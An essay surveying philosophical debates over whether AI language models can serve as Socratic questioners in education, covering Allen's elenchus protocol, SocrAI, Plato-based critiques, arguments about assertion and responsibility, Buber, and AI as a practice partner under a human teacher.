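The last example, from Allen, is not a contradiction in strict logic, since the street might have a roof over it. He wants the protocol to catch everyday inferences like this, which depend on what the words mean and have exceptions. This is partly why he treats the model's output as suggestions that the respondent can overrule.

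The respondent has three possible replies:

1. Retract: give up one of the commitments or denials.
2. Refine: reword one of them so that the conflict disappears.
3. Contest: reject the claim that there is a conflict.

A respondent who retracts or refines a claim has agreed that the original claims were incompatible, so the program changes the position and records the tension as an accepted inference. If the respondent contests the tension, the program deletes it and leaves the position as it was. The program saves its records after every change, so a session can resume weeks later. The model can also raise a challenge, which is a question about something vague that does not allege a conflict. Almost all of this behaviour comes from a 786-line document of instructions, which require the model to ask rather than assert, read each claim in its strongest plausible form before testing it, and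 keep a tension open until the respondent has dealt with it.

The model will sometimes be wrong. If it sees a conflict that isn't there, the respondent contests it and has wasted one turn. If it misses a real conflict, the respondent never gets a reason to think about it, and the record looks the same as it would if there were no conflict. Allen considers missed conflicts the more serious problem and leaves them to future work. He adds that the misses may be systematic, occurring wherever the model's training or reasoning is weak, in which case a second session with the same model would not find them either.

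The harm a false alarm does depends on who is answering, though. An expert can correctly reply that the two claims are compatible, but a fourteen-year-old who reads that two of her beliefs conflict may accept it and give up a true one.

Allen designed the protocol to record expert knowledge, not to teach, and tried it on one case with one expert. The expert had helped write PROV-O, a web standard that provides terms for recording where data came from. The model drew ten commitments from 350 words of the standard and raised seven challenges about points the text leaves vague. By the end, the expert had 19 commitments, no denials and no open tensions, and had accepted nine inferences. Six of the seven challenges matched problems the standard's designers had argued over, according to a later reconstruction from 8,820 emails and the records of 152 teleconferences.

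This is decent evidence that a model can ask an expert relevant questions, although the standard is public and the model's training data may have included some of the arguments about it. It is weaker evidence of refutation. The opening commitments came from a document, and the expert answered most of the challenges by adding a clarification. The expert withdrew only one claim, after the questioning brought out that one of the standard's terms could not be used for a purpose the expert had given it. Allen does not quite count this as a discovery, because the expert remembered the point from another document.

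### Two stones on a string

A student would use the protocol differently, and a lesson on falling bodies is a good way to see how. The argument in it is Galileo's, from 1638. Suppose a student believes that heavier bodies fall faster. To put numbers on it, she thinks that a large stone falls at speed 8 and a small one at speed 4. The model asks what would happen if somebody tied the small stone to the large one. She says the small one would hold the large one back, like a slow runner roped to a fast one. The model asks whether the two stones together weigh more than the large one alone, and she says of course they do. Her position now contains three commitments:

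- A: heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones.
- B: a slow body tied to a fast one holds it back.
- C: the two stones tied together are heavier than the large stone alone.

From A and C it follows that the pair falls faster than 8. From B it follows that the pair falls slower than 8. So the model proposes the tension A, B, C |∼, with nothing on the right because she has not denied anything. It had to ask about C first, because a tension can include only claims that she has already put into her position. Her possible replies include these:

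| Her reply | What she now thinks | Consistent? | Right about falling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracts A | Weight does not make bodies fall faster. | Yes | Yes, leaving air aside |
| Refines A | Of two balls of the same size, the heavier falls faster through air. | Yes | Yes |
| Retracts B | The small stone adds its weight, so the pair falls faster. | Yes | No |
| Refines B | The small stone holds the large one back on a long string, but tied tightly they are one heavy body. | Yes | No |
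| Contests the tension | A, B and C are all fine as they stand. | No | No |

If she retracts A, she might say instead that lighter bodies fall faster. The example of the stones refutes that too. The pair is heavier than either stone, so it should now be the slowest, but she would presumably expect the small, fast stone to pull the large one along. Once she drops that view as well, the natural one left is that weight makes no difference. She can keep B, which causes no contradiction when neither stone is slower than the other. Refining A has the advantage of preserving what she got right from watching leaves and stones fall, since the air does slow the leaf more.

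The student who retracts B has resolved the contradiction the wrong way without breaking any rule. Her beliefs are now consistent, so the program marks the tension as settled, and she may leave surer of a falsehood than when she arrived. A good questioner would go on to ask how the small stone could push if it falls more slowly by itself and so ought to lag behind. The student who refines B faces a similar question, because on her account a tighter knot would make the pair suddenly speed up. She may find this absurd and give up her account. But if she accepts it, no contradiction remains, and the question has to be settled by dropping two stones, a kind of test that isn't available to a student arguing about lies.

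Being able to contest a tension protects an expert from the model's mistakes, but it lets a student avoid correcting her own just as easily. If she contested a tension, Allen's program would delete it and let her keep all three claims. A version for schools would at least have to prompt her to explain why the claims do not conflict before deleting the tension.

### Choosing what to ask

The student had long held A and B but had never put them side by side until she was asked about the tied stones. A questioner who had asked about feathers or bicycles might have found nothing. The questioner therefore chose which of her beliefs to use as premises, and this is a real difficulty for the claim that the questioner's mind does not matter.

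In *The Maieutic Machine*, Rossi argues for AI that asks people questions when an answer would not help them think, but she also raises a difficulty with her own view. Whoever picks the assumption to challenge and decides when to stop shapes where the conversation goes, and people may not notice because questions seem less directive than statements. A student might believe that it is wrong to make animals suffer for our pleasure, that farm animals suffer, and that there is nothing wrong with eating meat. If the questioner starts with her lunch and brings up the farm later, giving up meat seems the obvious choice. If the questioner starts with the principle and finishes with her grandmother's Sunday roast, the principle looks too strict, though logic favours neither conclusion. A questioner who examined only the beliefs of one political party could unsettle a whole school without saying anything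 false.

A question can also steer someone toward a particular choice. Landes and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which is advice phrased as a question. Koralus gives a subtler example, in which a customer in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after long reflection. The delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area today. He worries about missing out and orders that instead, although he would not stand by popularity as a reason if he thought about it.

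Koralus therefore adds that a question leaves people in charge of their own views only if it helps them towards judgements they would still hold after considering the other questions that bear on the subject. He calls this erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. He also thinks that a system can help people reach it only if the system is, in some appropriate sense, seeking the truth itself. This is a large concession from somebody who wants such machines, because it means that the questioner's aims matter, although such an aim may not require feelings or consciousness. The requirement also fits the difference between one question and many. A joke can hit on a mistake by accident, but something has to guide a long series of questions, and the respondent has an interest in what that is.

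One reply is that human questioners are not neutral either. Koralus describes a good philosophy tutor whose own view guides which questions come up, though the student may never learn what that view is. The student has to face the questions but can answer them differently from the tutor, and they can end up disagreeing without either having failed. This seems right about a tutor, and it would be odd to hold machines to a standard that Socrates did not meet. However, a tutor has a handful of students, who also have other tutors, whereas one company's model could put the same selection of questions to millions. Koralus would let people own and configure their systems, choose between competing ones, and draw the questions from communities of inquirers they have joined voluntarily. These safeguards suit an adult choosing an assistant better than a pupil who gets whatever tutor the school has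 bought.

### An assistant for moral questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed an AI assistant that would question people about their moral decisions, years before chatbots could hold such a conversation. Moral enhancement means using technology to make people morally better, and others had proposed doing it with drugs or brain stimulation. Lara and Deckers preferred AI but rejected two ways of using it. In what they call exhaustive enhancement, a machine decides what is right and people do as it directs, so they stop practising moral judgement. In auxiliary enhancement, people enter their values and the machine works out what these recommend, which gives people no reason to question those values. In the Socratic version, the person gives an answer, the assistant examines it, and the person makes the final decision.

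The assistant checks the facts behind a judgement, asks for clear concepts, tests the logic, and compares the judgement with common opinion and with the debates in ethical theory. It also warns people when they are too tired or hungry to decide well, and advises them on how to carry out their decisions. Testing the logic comes closest to an elenchus. In their example, someone defends one action because it makes everyone happier, but demands another out of respect for a person, regardless of its effect on everyone's happiness. The assistant would point out the mismatch and ask for a further principle to reconcile the two.

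Lara and Deckers want an AI assistant to act as a Socratic questioner, though they do not think it would understand any of this. They argue that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity, and that they know of no computer that is sensitive to human interests. Their proposal is therefore a direct application of the argument from the respondent's own premises.

Their sample questions stray from it, however. "What do you mean with this word?" asserts nothing. "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" does assert something, but the person can check it by comparing the two assertions. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" is a verdict phrased as a question. Someone who isn't a scientist must either trust it or look it up, so the machine's reliability matters just as a human expert's would. The example about happiness and respect also contains a hidden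 assumption. Many philosophers think that both matter and that no single principle settles every conflict between them. A person who holds this view has not contradicted herself, and a machine that pressed her for a further principle would be arguing for a theory. In Allen's terms, this would be a false alarm that the designers had built in.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) names the assistant SocrAI and explains its neutrality more explicitly. SocrAI is neutral about which values people should hold but not about how they should reason, since it requires consistency, clear concepts and respect for evidence. Lara adds virtual reality, which would let people experience a situation from another person's position. He considers this neutral because it aims only at understanding how the other person feels, not at making the user want to help.

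Lara expects the objection that an assistant with no values cannot improve anyone. It might only make people better at arguing for what they already wanted, which is what Plato accused the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric, of doing. Lara replies that many widely held moral opinions would fail a demand for consistency, precision and facts. That is probably true, but some ugly ones would pass. Someone who thinks everyone should look after only themselves can be consistent. Lara could exclude this egoist, because he holds that a moral judgement must give equal consideration to everyone's interests. Most people would accept this requirement, but the egoist does not, so an assistant that applied it would no longer be neutral.

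Being refuted is also unpleasant. Lara accepts that SocrAI would confuse people and often lead them to abandon their beliefs. He thinks they would mind less if it behaved like the midwife of the *Theaetetus*, with no doctrine to push, but he admits that only people who already value an examined life would keep using it. Pupils do not choose their lessons for that reason. In *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?*, a Nautilus interview about the same kind of assistant, the interviewee favours more protection for children because they are still developing.

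Another objection is that better judgement does not always lead to better conduct. Lara and Deckers reply that good arguments can change what people care about, especially when people reach the conclusion themselves. They also expect a machine to persuade people more than a human partner would, because people regard machines as reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the attraction of a machine questioner, which was that the respondent need not trust it. People who change their minds because they think the machine is reliable are deferring to it. Landes and colleagues support the Socratic assistant as a way to avoid deference. They argue that someone who learns on authority that it is wrong to steal from a friend may not understand why, and will be no better at judging the next case.

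They also admit that the respondent still needs some trust in the questioner. Sonja laughs when Rahij asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she has a reason to check when Billy, a colleague trained in statistics, asks the same thing. Respondents have to think that a question deserves their time, so a designer must get people to take the machine seriously without simply believing what it says. People would soon dismiss a program that raised too many false alarms, as Sonja dismisses Rahij, and Allen's single wasted turn leaves out this further drawback.

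Lara also argues that SocrAI would have advantages over a human teacher using the same method. It would process more information, be available at any hour and in many languages, and lack the partisan feelings that people bring to moral argument. He would give it no face and no imitation of emotion, so that users do not grow attached to it and lose their independence. He thinks people would get used to its coldness, as they got used to the telephone, and that it might even suit those who are shy or quick to anger. In 2021 Lara thought conversation with machines was slow and sometimes ineffective. Today's models converse fluently, which strengthens that part of his case. His claim about partisan feelings is less secure, because a model without feelings can still pick up the leanings of the text it learned from and of the company that trained it.

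Two criticisms apply to AI moral enhancement in general. *Limitations of Computational Morality* finds that some proposals assume that moral expertise is possible and that designers could build it into a machine. This is a much bigger problem for a machine that gives moral advice than for one that only compares a person's claims with each other. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object that existing proposals leave out the way people are known to improve morally, by arguing with one another. This objection is fairly strong against SocrAI, since Lara imagines one user and one machine. Koralus's idea of drawing the questions from communities of inquirers partly answers it, because the questions would come from other people's arguments, even if a machine asks them.

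### Socratic Intelligence

Allen's protocol requires skill from the questioner, and Koralus adds an aim. Dirzyte and Patapas (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence be Socratic?*, ask for something more like a character. Their concept of Socratic Intelligence has five parts: epistemic curiosity, critical self-awareness, the analysis of assumptions, competence in dialogue, and intellectual humility. They assume that humans and artificial agents both learn by observing, interacting and reflecting on their interactions, and that what they learn depends on reinforcement and on their grasp of their own thinking. They propose that a tutoring system or language model with Socratic Intelligence could support human learning, and could also apply the Socratic method to its own processing to regulate what it claims to know.

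Any questioner needs to be able to analyse assumptions and handle dialogue. Curiosity and humility are harder to classify, because they can be understood as ways of behaving or as states of mind. A developer could build the behaviour into a chatbot. A curious questioner follows up an unexpected answer, and a humble one withdraws an objection that the respondent has answered. Allen's protocol already enforces such withdrawal by deleting any tension that the respondent contests. If curiosity and humility are states of mind, the questioner must really want to know and doubt itself. The argument from the respondent's own premises does not require this, because the student's three beliefs about lying conflict whatever the questioner feels about them.

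A model that questioned itself would face the difficulty that Callard described in people, who tend to agree with whatever they have just said to themselves. A second model could ask the questions instead, but if it had been trained on much the same text, it would probably miss many of the same contradictions.

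## The view that dialogue needs a partner who understands and answers for what it says

Many critics of AI tutors would object even to a model that never missed a contradiction, but they disagree about what it would lack. Some think it would not know enough, and others that nobody would answer for what it said. Philosophers who see dialogue as a meeting between persons think the model would not be a person. These objections often appear in the same article, but they need different replies.

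### What the questioner has to know

Stolz, Winterburn and Palmer (2024), in *Is learning with ChatGPT really learning?*, judge ChatGPT by Plato's theory of knowledge. Plato thought the proper objects of knowledge are Forms, perfect and unchanging things such as equality itself. He argued that two sticks are never equal in every respect, so people cannot have learned what equality is by looking at sticks. They must have known it before birth, so learning it is recollection, as Socrates tells Meno.

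Stolz and colleagues think that whatever fails as a student will fail as a teacher, so they first ask whether a model can learn. A model has embeddings, long lists of numbers that place words close together when people tend to use them together, but no soul that could have known the Forms. In GPT-3, the model they describe, each list had 12,288 numbers. The numbers come from what people have written, mistakes included, so at best they approximate the Forms. Stolz and colleagues also take from the *Theaetetus* the idea that knowing something requires one's own judgement. Plato's example is a jury that a skilled speaker hurries into a correct verdict. The jurors believe the truth but do not know it, and the model may be in the same position, since it absorbs text without working out for itself what is true.

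Socrates could lead the slave boy because he knew geometry and could see where the boy would go wrong. In the University of Adelaide's *AI and Plato clash*, Stolz says a teacher needs "a strong foundation of knowledge" and must anticipate how the student will reason. The models of the time made up facts and were poor at predicting students. Stolz and colleagues therefore advise caution in using them for Socratic teaching, though they say later models may do better.

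This account fits geometry better than it fits courage. Socrates knew about the diagonal, but he says he does not know what courage is, and nobody in the *Laches* finds out. If a questioner must have grasped the Form in question, Socrates fails the test on courage by his own admission, unless he is being ironic. On Benson's reading, he does not need the answer because he is only testing for consistency. Stolz and colleagues mistake the second half of the geometry lesson, where Socrates' questions lead to a result he already knows, for his whole method. A tutor that withholds answers does work this way, so their requirement is fair for an algebra tutor.

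Their demand that the teacher foresee the student's reasoning is easier to defend. Socrates had no definition of courage, but when he brought up the man who dives into a well, he evidently expected Laches to call the man brave and knew what trouble that answer would cause. He had to know something about Laches, what soldiers admire, and which claims follow from others. A questioner without such knowledge could only ask questions at random.

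Several of the points about models depended on GPT-3 and its immediate successors. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, so by the end of a long lesson it would have lost the student's first commitments. Current models can take in a whole book. Stolz and colleagues also cite tests in which GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent but, given the parent, struggled to name the celebrity. They take this as a sign that models do not understand what they handle. But the model had learned those facts in training, and models do much better when both halves of the inference are in the conversation, as a student's commitments are. Stolz and colleagues complained too that nobody had trained models for Socratic teaching, which companies have since begun to do.

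Chatbots make up facts less often than they did, but they still do it, and Pisan's tutor invented a source. Made-up facts matter less in an elenchus than in a lecture, though they can still do harm. Socrates refuted Laches' first definition by reminding him of what the Spartans did at Plataea. A model could cite a battle that never took place, and a student who knew no Greek history would give up her definition without good reason.

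Two of their points apply to a model of any size. First, developers finish a model's training by having people rank its replies and rewarding it for the kind people prefer, which is nothing like having one's beliefs examined. Second, a model's guiding questions lead towards whatever its training has put into it, and a more capable model might even steer more smoothly. The argument from the Forms also applies to any model, in that no upgrade will supply a soul, but it can persuade only readers who accept recollection. Anyone who thinks that children learn the word "equal" from sticks, stones and other people's talk will see a smaller gap between a child and a model.

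Stolz and colleagues raise another difficulty for students. In the *Meno*, Meno asks how people can look for something they do not know, since they would not recognise it if they found it. A student who learns from a chatbot is in a similar position, because she can catch its mistakes only if she already knows the subject. This problem is serious when the chatbot explains things, but much less so when the premises are her own beliefs.

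### Words without an author

The Monash University philosophers Gene Flenady and Robert Sparrow would object even to a model that was usually right. *Cut the bullshit* (Flenady and Sparrow, 2025) starts from the passage in Plato's *Phaedrus* where Socrates worries about the invention of writing. AI enthusiasts often use this passage against critics, suggesting that doubts about AI will come to look as quaint as Socrates' worries do now.

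Socrates complains that writing will weaken people's memories, and Flenady and Sparrow agree that it did, since people in oral cultures could remember far more. He also complains that a text reaches people who don't understand it as well as those who do, and that it is "incapable of defending or helping itself" when attacked, so it needs its "father", the author, to help it. Flenady and Sparrow think universities take this second complaint seriously without noticing. Universities put names on publications so that critics know whom to argue with, and they train students to read the texts of their subject. AI tutors bring text without an author into this system.

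Matusov, Smith and Shugurova (2023), in *Does ChatGPT4 have a dialogical self?*, quote the lines in which Socrates compares a text to a painting that keeps silent when anyone questions it. A chatbot does reply, and a student who asks it what it meant will get an explanation, often a good one. Plato's complaint about silence therefore no longer applies, but his complaint about the text's missing father, its author, still does, because the explanation has no more of an author than the sentence it explains.

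The title of the article comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that shows an "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter cares only about the effect on the audience and may say true things if they help. Flenady and Sparrow hold that AI output is bullshit in this sense, even when it is accurate, because developers design it to convince. This description fitted early chatbots better. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems with known answers, which ties their output partly to the truth, though the models themselves may not care about it.

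Their main argument does not need the insult. It relies on Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment, much as a respondent does in an elenchus. Someone who says that a coin is pure copper has to accept that it conducts electricity and cannot also call it aluminium. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, explain the view with two of Brandom's examples. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, and makes no move to leave, does not grasp what she has said. A parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" at red things may be a reliable detector, but it has not made a claim. Put together, the argument against AI tutors runs like this:

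1. To make a claim is to act. The speaker undertakes to defend the claim with reasons, and other people may blame the speaker if it was careless or false.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can undertake this.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So a machine makes no claims. Its sentences can support a belief only if a person vouches for them.
5. Teachers and students answer to each other. Students may challenge what a teacher says, and the teacher holds their work to the standards of the subject.
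6. So a machine cannot be a tutor. If a university tells students to check its output themselves, they alone become responsible for claims they are not yet able to judge.

Sparrow and Flenady support step 3 with an argument about bodies. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if they could feel remorse, and people recognise remorse in faces and voices. If someone said that a filing cabinet felt remorse, nobody would know how to check. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this argument is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would support the step equally well. Most philosophers who have written on the matter do deny it, but some of the passages Sparrow and Flenady quote concern only robots that existed at the time. In the title of a paper listed in *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), Reto Gubelmann describes speech acts as beyond language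 models "(For Now)". If a future machine could bear responsibility, steps 4 and 6 would no longer follow.

The move from step 3 to step 4 depends on Brandom. Sparrow and Flenady noted that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and not green, but wrote that it could not stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so only the point about responsibility still separates machines from people. Other philosophers are less sure that a program either asserts things fully or not at all. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, place chatbots at "the edge of assertion" and compare what they do with the early assertions of young children, whom adults do not hold fully responsible either.

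Step 4 can also be resisted, because people can vouch for machines. Someone with the right training who has watched a system for long enough may say that it is reliable, and others may then rely on it. In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) doubt that a chatbot's designers can vouch for it as an author vouches for a book, since they may never see the words that students read. They mention an older kind of teaching software, built like a choose-your-own-adventure story, whose programmer wrote every line and could stand behind it. A school could still vouch for a modern tutor in a weaker sense, by testing it, correcting it and taking the blame when it misleads someone. Sparrow and Flenady's complaint about universities that leave all the checking to students is a good one, and a university can meet it by doing the checking itself.

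### Whether a question needs someone behind it

The first four steps concern claims, but a tutor that only asks questions may seem to make none. Asking "Is courage always something noble?" asserts nothing, so there is no claim for anyone to vouch for.

A question can contain a claim. "Why do heavier bodies fall faster?" assumes that they do, and a student who tries to answer it has accepted a claim that nobody stated. *DRInQ* (2026), a project on how people use questions to mean more than they literally ask, groups questions by what the speaker is doing. Besides seeking information, a speaker can use a question to inform, advise, order, conclude or insult. "Do you really want to say that?" usually means that the student should not say it. One way to test a tutor's question is to rewrite it as a statement. If little meaning is lost, the tutor has made a claim, and someone needs to answer for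 it.

The questioner in an elenchus also has to make at least one real assertion, that the respondent's beliefs cannot all be true. The respondent can check this for herself, just as she could if the parrot had said it. Steps 1 to 4 are therefore a good argument against relying on a chatbot's history lessons, but they do little to rule out an elenchus that uses open questions.

Step 5 is harder to get around. Flenady and Sparrow think students come to care about a subject's standards because a teacher who cares about those standards has held students to them and let students hold the teacher to them in return. "How do you know?" is a demand for reasons, and on Brandom's view such demands belong to a practice whose members recognise each other's right to make them. In his chess example, I may think I play well, but I count as a good player only if players whose judgement I respect would say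 so.

Strong chess players now routinely take corrections from chess programs, which is awkward for the critics of machines. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that people have, in effect, vouched for the programs after watching them win. That seems right. A tutor can likewise build up a record of correct solutions in algebra, but nobody can compile one for questions about courage, where people disagree about which answers are correct. So a model has least standing to hold students to account in the conversations most like those of Socrates, though these are also the conversations in which students least need its testimony.

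Someone also has to answer for the choice of questions. Suppose a tutor spends a month finding contradictions in a pupil's religious beliefs and never examines her other beliefs. If the tutor is human, she can ask why, and the teacher may defend the choice, apologise or get into trouble with the head. A model will also generate reasons if she asks, but it has no job to lose and loses nothing by apologising. She can then complain only to the school or the company that supplied the tutor. Although the contradictions are real whoever is responsible for the questions, this is a reason for the school and the company to accept that responsibility openly before the lessons start.

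### The other person

Other critics think the main loss is the person on the other side of the conversation. *Philosophy, Dialogue, and Education* places Martin Buber, Emmanuel Levinas and Lev Vygotsky in one European tradition of dialogical philosophy, although the three make quite different claims.

Buber, a Jewish philosopher who wrote *I and Thou*, held that a person can treat what she meets as an It, something to experience and use, or address it as a Thou, with whom she stands in relation. He thought that the relation comes first and that a separate self emerges from it. Levinas wrote of the face of the other person, who always exceeds our categories and whose presence makes us responsible for them. Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, held that "we become ourselves through others", and that children first do in talk with other people what they later do in their own heads.

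One can argue from these three that the examined life needs another vulnerable person. A student is exposed when she lets someone question the beliefs she lives by. She changes because the other person is exposed too. They can take offence, misunderstand her, surprise her or turn out to be wrong, and she has to work out how things look to them. She can insult a chatbot, break off mid-sentence and come back a week later without apologising, and it will keep answering. She might become good at examining claims without learning anything about the patience and tact needed to examine them with other people.

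Vygotsky gives this view the least support. He was explaining where habits of thought come from, and if a child can learn to ask herself her mother's questions, she might learn to ask herself a model's questions too. Experiments could test this. Levinas gives the view the most support, since nothing a model could write would give it a face in his sense. Buber is harder to place. Wegerif and Major (2018), in *Buber, educational technology, and the expansion of dialogic space*, think he never dealt adequately with technology, and they apply both his I-Thou and I-It attitudes to it instead of treating it only as an It.

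Buber also wrote about Socrates in more than thirty texts, often only in passing. Šajda (2025), in *A Precursor to Dialogical Philosophy?*, finds both admiration and doubt in them. In *I and Thou* Buber admired Socrates as "the I of endless dialogue", who went out to meet real people. In a 1928 lecture he contrasted Socrates with the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who invented his conversation partners, so no real Thou was present. A student talking with a chatbot is in a similar situation, except that the invented party asks the questions.

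In the classroom, however, Buber turned against the Socratic method. When the American educator Robert Hutchins compared Buber's teaching to that of Socrates, Buber replied that he revered Socrates but was "against" using Socratic questions in education, and he called Socrates' own questions "moves in a sublime dialectical game". Šajda reports that in 1950 Buber still listed three kinds of question for adult education: those that check what students know, Socratic questions that make them realise they lack knowledge, and genuine questions, from which the teacher learns something about the students' experience. By 1961 he wanted teachers of adults to ask only genuine questions. In a note of 1964 he complained that Socrates knows the right answer and "at first 'ironically' withholds it".

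That last complaint describes a modern answer-withholding tutor almost exactly, but it is less fair to Socrates, at least on courage. Critics who cite Buber against AI tutors must also accept that he objected to a kind of question, so his objection applies equally to human teachers who ask it. He would presumably have disliked most of what human teachers do in the name of Socrates. He required the teacher to be learning and to welcome surprising answers, which is close to Callard's condition that the asker must want to know. A model can produce a question of the right form, such as "What happened the last time you had to be brave?", and use the reply to choose its next question. Whether it learns anything about the student in Buber's sense, or simply has more text to work with, depends on what one thinks is going on inside it.

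### Looking for a self in ChatGPT

Matusov and colleagues tried to find out by talking to ChatGPT. They used a theory on which a person's self consists of many "I-positions", each with its own voice, so that a woman's view as a parent may conflict with her view as a professional. Between 19 June and 10 July 2023, Eugene Matusov held a long conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4). Earlier attempts to trick it into revealing its own views had only produced defensive replies, so this time he treated it as a partner from whom he would hide nothing. He asked it to answer his colleagues' suspicions, sought its advice on a teaching dilemma, and listed it as an author of the article.

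ChatGPT told him that it presented perspectives from its training data and held none of them. When he asked what it had learned from the conversation, it gave him a summary. Mark Smith, a co-author, noticed that its advice on the dilemma favoured complying with the institution over the student's education. Matusov concluded that it has no dialogical self and produces "it-positions", views with no speaker committed to them.

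The conversation itself gives little support to this conclusion. Matusov observes that ChatGPT's designers made it stress that it has no feelings or beliefs, so its denials are no better evidence than claims to have them would have been. He also argues that no text could settle the matter, because a position becomes personal through the living body of whoever holds it. If so, any conversation, however moving, would have led him to the same conclusion. It follows from a theory about bodies, which one can accept or reject without reading the chat.

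Olga Shugurova, the third human author, gives a different reason. She argues that ChatGPT takes no part in dialogue at all because it cannot begin a conversation or say anything unprompted. This argument is less convincing today because a developer can easily set a tutor to write to a student first, and chatbots that forgot each conversation in 2023 can now draw on earlier ones.

Matusov still got something out of the exchange. He treated each it-position as one that some imaginary person might hold, and argued with that person in earnest. He calls the result a one-sided dialogue, a little like reading a dead author, except that the author once meant what they wrote. *ChatGPT, Martin Buber's I-It and Ours* (Liberties, 2026) also describes its writer being drawn, alone at home, into an intense exchange with a chatbot about Maimonides and Spinoza.

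Both are accomplished scholars who brought their own questions. A student in an elenchus can use a partner's position differently, by trying to refute it. In the *Gorgias*, Polus questions Socrates first, and he can try to refute him because Socrates has said what he thinks. A student can also ask a model for a view and attack it, but she has not refuted anyone if the model drops the view at her first objection or would have defended the opposite just as readily.

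### Understanding and sentience

These objections involve two different claims that people often confuse. The first is that a model understands nothing, neither what words mean nor how one claim bears on another. The second is that a model is not sentient, meaning it has no feelings or experiences. A dog can feel fear without understanding a definition of courage, but it is an open question whether something could understand the definition without being able to feel fear.

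Brandom distinguishes sapient creatures, who give and ask for reasons, from merely sentient ones such as parrots. On his account, a parrot's feelings do not turn its squawk into a claim. Sentience is therefore not enough for understanding, and a critic who thinks it is necessary needs a further argument.

Some critics link what AI lacks as a partner in dialogue to its lack of feeling, a body or consciousness. In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady give two reasons for thinking that AI output is indifferent to truth: "unfeeling machines" cannot care about anything, and AI has no access to the world except through what people have written about it. The first reason concerns sentience. The second concerns knowledge, and unlike the first, it would weaken if the model had cameras and could check things for itself. Matusov lists beliefs, responsibility, emotions and sexuality together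 as things that a body supplies. When Stolz and colleagues consider whether a model could ever have the discernment that Plato asks for, they turn to whether it might be conscious.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady argue step by step from the claim that a model has no feelings to the claim that it does not understand. They say that remorse requires feelings, responsibility requires remorse, assertion requires responsibility, and meaning requires assertion. Each link is open to dispute, and a reader who rejects any one of them can agree that a model feels nothing and still think that it understands a good deal.

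For teaching, the two claims have quite different consequences.

| What one might want from a questioner | If it understands nothing | If it feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the same belief in different words | Ruled out, except by matching patterns in the text | Still possible |
| Seeing that two beliefs conflict | Ruled out, except where a mechanical check will do | Still possible |
| Changing its view for a good reason | Ruled out | Still possible |
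| Answering for its questions | Ruled out | Ruled out, if responsibility requires remorse |
| Being at a loss together with the student | Ruled out | Ruled out, if being at a loss is a feeling |
| Having something to lose in the conversation | Still possible, as with an animal | Ruled out |

Some critics grant that a model behaves in every way as if it understood, but deny that it really does. They may be right, but their claim affects whether anyone has understood the student and whether she should call the exchange a dialogue, not whether the model can find the contradiction in her beliefs about lying. Other critics, when they deny that a model understands, mean that it will misread students and miss contradictions in their beliefs. If that is true, it will ask bad questions, whether or not we call the exchange a dialogue.

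The two claims also differ in how anyone could check them. Asking the model doesn't help with either. Jessica (2026), in *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense*, describes a common reply to people who object to using words like "belief" and "understanding" for AI, which is that humans do not report their own minds reliably either. The reply removes one poor reason for withholding the words, but it gives no reason for applying them. Understanding has better tests than self-report, such as giving a model a muddled sentence from a fourteen-year-old and seeing whether it restates what she meant, notices when she has changed her mind, and picks the question that brings out the conflict in her views. No such test exists for feeling, because a model trained on human writing has read many descriptions of what it is like to be hurt and could produce one without feeling anything.

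## The view that AI is a practice partner under a human teacher

The previous two views concern whether a model could take Socrates' place. Some philosophy teachers can leave that question open because they want a model for a smaller job. A student tries out an argument on the model and answers its objections, and a person who knows the subject judges how well she did. Similarly, a ball machine can give a tennis player good practice without knowing anything about tennis, as long as a coach watches her strokes.

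Supporters of this view concede a lot to the critics. Nobody has to vouch for the model's claims, because the student's job is to attack them and the teacher is responsible for the lesson. Supporters also give up the ambition of the first view, since they think the exchange can be worthwhile without being an elenchus.

### A conversation in place of a paper

Smithson and Zweber (2024), in *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models*, propose that introductory philosophy courses shift from papers to graded conversations between a student and a model. Both teach at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They start from what a paper is for. No teacher who sets a first-year essay on utilitarianism expects a new argument about it. The teacher wants the student to practise following one line of thought and dealing with objections, and models get in the way of this:

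1. With hardly any philosophical effort, a student can use a model to produce a paper that looks impressive, at least to her.
2. Many students will therefore do so, whatever their teachers try.
3. A student who does this practises nothing.
4. So many students will hand in papers without getting any better at philosophy.

The argument holds however good AI-written papers are and whether or not teachers can spot them. A teacher who catches every case can give fair grades, but the students who cheated have still learned nothing. Smithson and Zweber set questions that the models of the time failed, showed their classes the failures, and warned them about the cheats they had already caught, but many students still submitted a model's work.

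They also argue that the weakness predates the models. Suppose one student copies the structure of a sample paper and swaps in her own examples. Another writes down the first objection he thinks of, which happens to be important. A third tries several structures, thinks through several objections and discards the weak ones. All three may hand in much the same paper. Smithson and Zweber call this distance between the product and the thinking behind it the "thought-process gulf". A teacher who doubts that a student understood her own argument cannot ask the paper to explain it. Smithson and Zweber cite the complaint in the *Phaedrus* that writing cannot defend itself. Flenady and Sparrow use that complaint against AI tutors, while Smithson and Zweber apply it to the student's paper.

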